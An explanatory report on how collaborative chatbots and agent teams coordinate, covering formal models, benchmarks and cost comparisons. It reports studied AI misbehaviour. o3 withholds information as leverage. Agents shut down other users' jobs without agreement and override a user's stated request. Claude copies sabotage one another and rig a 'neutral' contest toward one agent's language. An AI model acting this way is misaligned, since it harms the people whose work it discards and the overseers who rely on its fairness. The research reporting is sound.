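# Collaborative chatbots: how they coordinate, share information and learn with people and with each other

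## What it means for a chatbot to share an objective

A collaborative chatbot is a conversational program that works toward the same goal as its partner, which may be a person, another chatbot, or a group of both. Examples include a travel assistant that helps someone plan a weekend and two coding programs that each write half of the same app. A customer-service bot whose operator wants to keep refunds low is a more doubtful case, because the customer wants something else. Much of the vocabulary for describing such partnerships comes from linguists and planning theorists of the 1980s and 1990s, who were thinking of people and robots.

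### From chatbot to agent

In this report, a chatbot is a program built on a large language model that converses in ordinary language. The model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and providers measure and charge for use by the token. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside that window, such as last week's conversation or a colleague's screen, affects its next reply.

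An agent is a chatbot that can also act, for example by running code, searching or editing files. Most of the difference is an ordinary program around the model, which puts the instructions, the task and a description of the available tools into the context window. If the model's reply contains a correctly formatted tool request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

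Connecting two agents takes little extra machinery. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents, each in an isolated workspace with its own copy of the code and a limit of 100 actions. The agents exchanged messages through a database, and each message appeared in the recipient's prompt at its next step. So an agent learned what its partner had found only if the partner sent it in a message.

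Two or more agents, or agents and people, form a team when they work on one task. In its research on "AI organizations," Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a narrower definition that also requires the agents to take on different roles and communicate with one another.

### One payoff, several players

Partners share an objective when a single measure of success applies to them as a group. This definition leaves open whether a chatbot wants anything. The CooperBench glossary defines collaboration as working toward a shared goal and coordination as the ability to act and communicate in accordance with others, so a team can collaborate without being able to coordinate.

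The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define it for *m* agents. At each step the world is in some state *s*. Every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine, with some element of chance, the next state and the reward. Each agent then receives its own private observation, which may reveal only a sliver of the state. The agents' problem is to

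maximize E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜᵐ) ], where each aₜⁱ depends only on what agent *i* has itself observed up to time *t*.

E is the average over chance, and the sum runs over the time steps. R has no agent index because all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at a partner's expense. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game.

Agents that share an objective can still fail, as an example in a proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows. Two agents have to tile a floor. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each names a tile for its square without seeing the other's. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal floor. Suppose there are three colors, neighboring squares must differ, and the corner must be black. A black-and-white checkerboard and a black-and-gray one are both legal. If one agent follows the first pattern,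 the other follows the second, and both get the same square, one may answer white and the other gray. They then lose the point even though each followed a legal pattern.

The agents could settle on a floor beforehand, but finding the best joint policy is very hard in general. For a single agent that sees everything, the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no such efficient method exists for two or more agents with private observations, and that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For tasks with no fixed end, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an algorithm that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. These results concern worst cases and exact solutions, and an everyday task may be far easier. But they do show that sharing a goal doesn't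 make several agents equivalent to one. Agents would come close to that if communication were instant and used no resources, since they could pool everything they see, but real messages take time and, for chatbots, tokens.

CooperBench tests the same situation in working software. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents one feature apiece to add to the same code. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features and checked that it passes all the tests, so the two assignments are always compatible. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded on only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that did both features. Newer models have since replaced those two, but the difficulty remains. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, reported that agents work together efficiently when they can treat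 each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but still stumble when they have to deal with each other as distinct, long-lived peers.

### Common ground and joint plans

Peers are harder to work with than tools, partly because they have to keep track of what the other knows. Common ground is what partners know and know that they both know. Two colleagues may each have read that a meeting moved from three o'clock to four, but if neither knows that the other read it, both may turn up at three so as not to leave the other waiting. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build common ground in conversation. A speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He confirms, and she says no. Only that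 last answer shows Alan that she understood his question. People aim for understanding that is good enough for their purpose, but they want more evidence of it than a lack of complaints, such as a nod, continued attention or a next remark that fits. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener repair it. For a pair of agents, the nearest equivalent of common ground is text that is in both context windows, together with some sign, such as a fitting reply, that the other agent has used it.

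To act together, partners also need a joint plan, which consists of a division of the work and the mutual belief that each partner will do their part and that the parts add up to the goal. *Plans for Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1988) illustrates this with two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower of both colors. Their plan is more than one child's plan for a blue tower with gaps in the right places added to the other's plan for a green one. Grosz and Sidner call it a SharedPlan and define it with six clauses. The partners must mutually believe that each can carry out their own actions, that those actions fit together to produce the result, that each intends to do their actions, and that each intends to reach the goal by doing them. The last two clauses require the partners to actually have both intentions. Some theorists had objected that mutual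 belief is too much to ask of people who are merely talking. Grosz and Sidner answer that it is crucial for joint action, because without it nobody can act with any assurance. The partners don't have to spell everything out, since people who know they are making a plan together can fill in many of the missing pieces themselves. On this account, most working conversations are partial SharedPlans, in which the partners have agreed to make a plan but haven't finished it.

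*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) argues that two agents can intend the same thing, and each know that the other does, and still lack the commitment that makes a team. Its test case is a convoy, which *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team. A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. If A realizes that he has no idea where B lives, his goal has become impossible, and nothing in the agreement stops him from dropping it and speeding away. Or B might pull over with car trouble, and A might conclude that B now knows the way. Levesque and colleagues repair the agreement with a joint persistent goal, to which each partner stays committed until both *mutually* believe that it is achieved, impossible, or no longer worth pursuing for their original reason. A partner who privately discovers that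 the goal is achieved or impossible may stop working on it, but must then make it a goal to let the other know. This duty to report follows from the commitment itself, so the partners don't have to negotiate it separately. The theory idealizes a good deal. For instance, it assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which a dropped connection can prevent.

### A worked example: planning an outing

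Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, turned common-payoff problems of this kind into games that a computer can score. In one of them, Planning, a person wants to visit three places in a city and a chatbot acts as the travel agent. The person knows their own tastes, assigned by the game as ten preferences (for Wi-Fi, say) on a rough scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, along with a budget and a dislike of long trips. The chatbot has a searchable database of restaurants, parks and museums with their prices, locations and features. The two exchange messages, but only the chatbot can propose an itinerary, and only the person can accept it, after seeing its score.

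Then both get the same score. The quantity to maximize is

R(itinerary) − Σₜ C(mₜ),

where R adds up how well each stop matches the person's preferences and subtracts for travel between stops, and C is the cost of each message *m*. Lin and colleagues rescale R so that the worst possible itinerary scores 0 and the best scores 1. They describe the whole thing as a Dec-POMDP in which the actions are messages and formal decisions.

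Suppose a chatbot is choosing between a museum itinerary and a park itinerary. If the person likes museums, the museum itinerary is worth 0.9 and the park itinerary 0.5; if not, they are worth 0.4 and 0.8. If both tastes are equally likely, either itinerary is worth 0.65 on average. Asking whether the person likes museums lets the chatbot propose the better one, which raises the average to 0.85, so asking is worthwhile if the cost term for the question is below 0.2. A vaguer question has about the same cost term and may not reveal which itinerary is better.

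Lin and colleagues collected 409 dialogues across three games with people in both roles. In Planning, these pairs reached about 90% of the maximum score. When 13 participants played 77 dialogues with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) as the assistant, the pairs scored lower than the human pairs and used more words. The model would get stuck on near-identical proposals, and it asked broad questions like "Do you have any other preferences?" when a sharper one would have narrowed the search. Scores fell further when GPT-3 played both roles, which suggests that the human partners had been making up for some of its failures.

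Poor communication explains only part of the shortfall. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3 an entire human dialogue and asked it to supply only the final proposal. In Planning it still scored well below the people, so it was also bad at working out the best itinerary from information it already had. But some failures were plainly about partnership. The assistant would agree to one course of action and then propose another, which Lin and colleagues describe as a failure to understand joint commitment. Yet when GPT-4 labeled every message as a question, an explanation, a proposal and so on, the researchers found no major differences between the human pairs and the mixed ones. GPT-3's scores are not a guide to the ability of today's models, but the game still shows that a chatbot can talk like a partner without reaching the decision that a good partner would help reach.

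The other two games change who knows what. In Assignment, two players match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each player sees each fit score with a probability of 0.4, and the game multiplies each player's scores by a secret constant so that the players can't compare them directly. In Mediation, one assistant books flights for two travelers who can't talk to each other and whose wishes may conflict.

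An earlier paper, *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017), put two chatbots in this position with a game called MutualFriends. Each player has a private list of five to twelve friends, with details such as school, employer and hobby, and exactly one friend is on both lists. The players chat until both select that friend. The researchers collected 11,157 dialogues between people and used them to train a neural network, DynoNet. Two copies of DynoNet found the friend in 96% of games, compared with 82% for pairs of people, although the people needed fewer guesses per success. Many of the human pairs' failures happened because a player left the chat early.

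A hand-written rule-based program also did well, with 90%, but it got there by mentioning almost twice as many names and details as DynoNet did. Its human partners' biggest complaint was that it wasn't "listening" or "understanding". In *BEDA* (2025), agents built on large language models play the same game, with a limit of 20 turns.

### Where people use such systems in late 2026

Software development has gone furthest. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, February 2026) describes a new option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lets a lead agent delegate to several teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel. When the lead hands out a well-defined part and gets a result back, this is close to the tool-like cooperation that agents already handle well.

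The other growth area is team chat. Until recently most people used a chatbot alone, in a private window. Anthropic's product head Cat Wu called that "very single player" when she spoke to Fortune (2026) about Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag*, each channel has one Claude that deals with everyone there. When someone tags it with a request, it splits the task into stages and works through them, and anyone in the channel can pick up where the last person left off. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) lists data analysis, support tickets and bug hunting among its uses inside the company.

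Slack's owner, Salesforce, followed in August with Slack Code, which puts coding agents from several companies into shared channels where a whole team can watch and steer them (Nuñez, 2026). In November, Catugal (2026) described Virtana agents that trace faults across a company's computer systems and recommend a fix, which an engineer can approve without leaving the Teams or Slack thread. An agent in a shared channel takes requests from several people at once, and they don't always want the same thing.

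## Setting the objective and deciding whom it serves

A builder can give several agents a common goal by writing it into their instructions or by training the models on a reward that depends on the whole team's performance. Most builders rent their models and can't retrain them, so they rely on instructions, but agents told to cooperate don't always do so.

### Telling agents to cooperate

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested this in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks to finish, each needing four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. The agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and they keep a copy of whatever they send. Their instructions are to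 "maximize the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate. A finished task earns $10,000 of pretend money for the agent that submits it, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's revenue but helps raise the group's.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it's complete. A simple program that followed these rules finished about 204 tasks. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, and teams of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the stronger o3 reached only 17%.

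To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it knew how to ask and when to submit. When software sent the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private reasoning also suggests that it was reluctant to share. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one note called a piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game involved no bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 never reasoned like this. Reluctance is a less certain explanation for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the maximum when software did the asking. Something else, perhaps the number of requests, may have caused its low score.

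Spelling out the three-step policy in the prompt raised o3's output by 83%. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled it, to about half the maximum. The money was fictional and o3 had no extra training, which suggests that it took its objective partly from the payoffs and not just from the stated goal. Newer models have replaced all eight that Yadav and colleagues tested, and eight is too few to show how capability and cooperation are related in general. Still, a builder can write down the procedure as well as the goal without losing anything.

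### Rewarding the team in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Agents learn poorly when each one simply receives the team's score, even though this is the obvious way to train a team and matches the common-payoff model exactly. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) explains that lazy agents get higher rewards than they deserve and have no reason to improve, while diligent agents get low rewards for good actions when a lazy teammate spoils the result. Working out how much reward each agent deserves is called the credit problem. It is especially difficult for chatbots because a run can produce a long record of messages but only one score, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out.

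Suppose a researcher agent gathers facts and a writer agent turns them into a report, which a grader marks out of 10. In one attempt, the researcher is careful but the writer is poor, and the report gets 5. In another, the researcher is sloppy but the writer is excellent, and the report gets 8. If both agents are rewarded with the report's score, training pushes the researcher toward sloppiness.

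The difference reward corrects this by paying each agent only for the difference it made:

Dᵢ = G(the whole team) − G(the team without agent *i*),

where G is the team's score. Say the writer working alone would have scored 1 in the first attempt and 7 in the second. The researcher's reward is then 5 − 1 = 4 for the careful work and 8 − 7 = 1 for the sloppy work, so training now favors care. The correction doesn't bend the goal, because nothing agent *i* does can change the second term. Whatever raises its own reward by one point also raises the team's score by one point. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a version of this the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), a training method built on difference rewards beat every method it was compared with on two benchmark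 team tasks, and its advantage held up much better as the number of agents grew. That was with the true scoring function available, which is often not the case.

Difference rewards give no credit for duplicated work. If two agents find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, even though the team would have missed the bug if both were absent. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds when it joins the team over every order in which the agents could have joined. Each finder then gets half the credit, but the number of sub-teams to score doubles with every agent added.

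The comparison also requires the score of a hypothetical team. With robots, measuring that score would mean resetting the world, so older methods usually estimated it. A conversation between chatbots is text, so a program can return to any message, replace it and run the rest again. According to *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), recent methods also rerun the task with an agent removed. These reruns generate a lot of extra text, so *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a comparison that often needs little or no text beyond what the team has already produced.

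All of these methods start from a team score. When the agents work for different people, someone must first decide how much each person's wishes count in that score.

### When each agent has its own user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when nobody has decided whom the objective serves. Products already put people in this position. The paper mentions a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart, and OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

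The study used four environments with simulated users and 77 scenarios. Each user has their own goal, and all of them draw on one limited resource. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, serves everyone. In another, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. The third is the same but without messages. Most scenarios ran 20 times per arrangement. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment. These models can handle each request on its own, so differences in results between the arrangements should come from coordination.

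The coordinator did better in all four environments. These are the results for the two Claude models, with Opus 5 first in each pair:

| What the users share | What counts as success | Coordinator | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of the fixes that made the release, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
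| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| A group food order or booking | One user's particular request honored | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

In one scenario about a shared token budget, Nadia needs 40 test runs for an executive review on Monday, Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a job that can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens and have 100 million. The users explain what is at stake for them, but nobody ranks the jobs, so the agents have to compare the stakes themselves. Doing nothing is a bad option because every job starts automatically within 25 minutes, and the budget can be used up on work that never finishes. Yet many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents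 and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents did something, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Other agents acted too freely. The GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A group score can therefore improve while some of the people the agents are supposed to serve lose their work without being asked.

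Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others, and teams of every size improved. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams with a leader beat the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users. The comparison slightly favors the leaders, because they were told to put the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

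The release environment shows that a leader needs guidance on priorities. Four programmers each want a fix merged before a deadline, but the test machines can't test all four in time. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% of the best result to 38%, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. Teams did far better when the leader and the agents all had the release manager's priority order and the leader immediately dropped the lowest-priority fix. Teams of both models then averaged 97% over the three scenarios, though with only five runs of each. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

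At the clinic, urgent patients ring a practice that is already full, so an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook that patient. In half of the scenarios, the facts arrive in pieces. For example, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls about moving next week's test. More than an hour later, his daughter rings about her inhaler and tells a different agent that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. Teams trailed the coordinator by the widest margin in scenarios like this, but missing information was only part of the problem. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 teams failed in these scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often offered a later day or some other alternative. Messages between agents didn't help much either. For most models, teams that couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes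 did as well or better.

Clear instructions did help. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put off an urgent patient with an alternative, to act on news from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates for their coordinators. But the coordinators never received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than one agent. The original gap is biased in favor of the single agent, because the researchers selected clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle.

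In the last environment, the agents arrange a shared food order or a trip for 4, 8 or 16 people, one of whom has a particular request. In one food order, Darius, who has celiac disease, left a note asking the team not to spend its $92 limit on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, since two plain gluten-free sides would do. Honoring the note leaves ten cents of the limit unspent. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, an agent overrode the request at least once, for example by removing something the person wanted. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against a person's. The data don't show that either behavior caused the poor results.

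There is more evidence for timing as an explanation. A message reaches an agent only at its next turn, so the agent can place the order before the message enters its context window. In runs that ended with an order or booking, the responsible agent had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but the request was in its context window at the moment it committed only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers repeated failed runs with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of these runs and Sonnet 5 teams in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated unchanged. Giving one lead agent sole control of checkout did no better than repeating the runs unchanged. Agents honored the request only 56% to 68% of the time even when it was in their context window, so unread messages can't be the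 whole explanation.

Using one agent for everyone doesn't settle the matter. The coordinator in these tests could see everything, including Darius's health notes, and real users may not agree to that. People from different organizations may have no common agent. A single agent can also struggle to serve several people at once. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that do this in one conversation. The best system completed about 65% of tasks that involved tools, and results were worse for groups of four to seven people than for groups of two or three.

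Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the environments, all but the software release one, as a benchmark of 74 scenarios called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a messaging team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which is too many for most researchers to do this kind of testing.

### When the instructions contradict each other

Those users competed for a resource but could usually compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which compromise was much harder. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

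The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to undermine each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent forced the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Others never settled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had first won by force and then reversed its win. The agents that reached a truce often worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile, and asked a person to step in.

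A truce didn't always serve the users, though. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents made up rules among themselves for a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers conceded. Two of the three users then didn't get what they had asked for. One agent favored tests that looked neutral but would probably suit its own language.

### What to write down before starting

In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, the advice is to put a team's information where agents can search it, because for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." For a team like the one with the overnight budget, a builder would need to write down:

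- The goal, in a form that someone can check in the morning. "Finish the most valuable jobs by 9:00 within 100 million tokens" gives the agents more to work with than "do your best for everyone". Agents can learn some of what each person wants by asking, but they need to know what they are asking for.
- The people the agents serve, including those who never give them an instruction, such as the clinic patient whose routine appointment has to move.
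- The priorities when those people's wishes clash, preferably as an order with a rule for what drops out first. Nadia's review might come first and Rosa's job last. The note should also cover what an agent may not do to another person's work, even if the group's score would rise.
- Who decides when the note doesn't cover a case, and how to reach them. This can be a lead agent, if the others know to follow it, but two people who want the same program in different languages need a person to choose. The same line should name whoever is responsible for safety checks, which teams of agents can neglect.

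## Deciding whether to use more than one agent

After writing down the objective, a builder must decide how many agents should work on it. Several agents can search in different places at once, and one can check another's work. But each agent sees less of the whole task, and the messages they send to make up for this use tokens and omit information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss the "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

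To find out whether a team of agents is worth having, a builder compares its score with that of one agent doing the whole task, called the single-agent baseline. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a team usually spends more, and one agent with the same budget might have improved just as much.

### Which tasks split well

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent can depend on the task. In one case from the records that Kim and colleagues examined, the task was to answer a question about a company merger. A single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then followed one lead after another without researching the question broadly enough. In a team, one agent took the regulatory news, another the filings and another the effect on operations, and a lead agent combined their findings. The three agents could each start without the others' results.

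The other case comes from a planning game based on Minecraft, where the task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. But the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did anything useful, and the messages used up tokens that the team could have used for the task.

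Even when a task can be divided among agents, copies of one model may not search as widely as their number suggests. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues gave a single agent and a team the same prompts on tasks that call for many different ideas, and the single agent's ideas were consistently more varied. Some of the variety that earlier work credited to teams may therefore have come from the prompts.

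The cost of a team also rises with its size. If every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents and 496 for 32. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave web development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Total token use kept rising with team size, while tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Wu and colleagues treat that low point as the most efficient size. But a builder pays for total tokens, and these runs didn't measure the quality of the apps, so the results are no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

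Good design can reduce some of this overhead. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish messages to a shared store, nobody assigns jobs, and each agent reads only a limited amount. Results kept improving up to 128 agents, while the comparison systems showed shrinking or negative returns. The paper attributes those returns to agents reading each other's output without limit.

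### The largest controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing the work. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They compared five ways of organizing the work: a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program joins at the end, a centralized team under a lead agent, a decentralized team whose members all talk to each other, and a hybrid with a lead agent and some direct talk between members. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout and matched the budget at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

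The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the percentage change from that score for the best and worst team architectures. For example, +80.8% on the finance benchmark means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
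| Workbench (office tasks with many tools) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (the Minecraft game) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Averaged over everything tested, teams lowered the score by 0.3%. This average doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a team for a particular task, because it combines large gains in finance with large losses in planning.

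The researchers also counted turns, meaning rounds in which a model writes something and gets a response. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With a total of 4,800 tokens, the single agent has about 670 tokens for reasoning per turn and the centralized team about 170. Kim and colleagues conclude that, when the total is fixed, agents in teams of more than three or four have too few tokens for reasoning.

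It isn't clear how strictly the token budget was fixed. The single agent and the centralized team had almost identical success rates, at 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. They can't have used the same total number of tokens, so the budget must have been matched on only some of them.

Kim and colleagues' most quoted estimates are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that centralized teams hold this to 4.4 times. They calculated these factors from the token records of each run to measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. Wrong answers increased far less. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%, and centralized teams failed on 53.7%. The independent design was also deliberately simple, since the program that joined the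 agents' answers didn't compare them or take a vote. A lead agent that cross-checked the parts did catch some mistakes, such as logical contradictions, which fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. But the extra work of checking roughly cancelled out these gains, since the overall success rate didn't improve.

### Where the 45% rule comes from

The finding that builders are most likely to act on is that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a formula with 20 parameters that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 scores. The part that concerns the number of agents is roughly

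(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × N,

where N grows with the number of agents and P is the single agent's score, expressed in standard deviations above the average. The bracket is positive when P is low and negative when it is high. It reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%.

That threshold is uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it may well be zero. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

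The full formula fits modestly, accounting for about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The formula is better at choosing among architectures. It picks the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing.

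A check on two benchmarks looks stronger. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four team architectures would beat a single agent. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so the uncertainty is about 20 points either way.

Chance can also make teams seem to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, as Yang and Shi (2026) show with a short proof in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Suppose that one agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. On samples of 20 tasks where the team solves exactly half, it seems to lose 10 points if the single agent happens to solve 60%, and to gain 10 if the agent happens to solve 40%. This doesn't prove the rule wrong, but it means that part of the pattern would appear even if the rule were false.

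*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. In that version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### What a team costs per point

Newer models score far above 45% on many tasks, so a builder in late 2026 will often start above the level where adding agents tends to help. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model evaluation company Vals AI, tested two such models in October, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models built 50 web applications from written specifications. Other agents then tested each finished app by clicking through it, and the score is the share of these tests that the app passed.

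Each model worked alone and as a team, in which a lead agent could hand parts of the job to as many as five subagents at once. Both arrangements ran at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Each of the eight setups ran once.

| Setup | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium effort, one agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
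| Sol, medium effort, team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum effort, one agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum effort, team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium effort, one agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus, medium effort, team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus, maximum effort, one agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Opus, maximum effort, team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

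Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and most of the extra money went on rereading context. Each subagent has its own context window, containing the specification and its work so far, which the model rereads in full at each call. In the Opus teams at maximum effort, the subagents reread a median of 224 million tokens per app, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

Only one team, Sol at medium effort, was clearly better than its single agent, gaining 7.3 points (confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4). The other three differences were small enough to be chance.

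Dividing the extra cost by the extra points puts the options on one scale:

| Change | Points gained | Extra cost per app | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol at medium effort: add a team | 7.3 | $1.85 | $0.25 |
| Sol alone: raise effort from medium to maximum | 11.4 | $3.60 | $0.32 |
| One agent at medium effort: replace Sol with Opus | 13.9 | $2.86 | $0.21 |
| Sol at maximum effort: add a team | 1.4 | $3.72 | $2.66 |
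| Opus at maximum effort: add a team | 3.4 | $98 | $29 |

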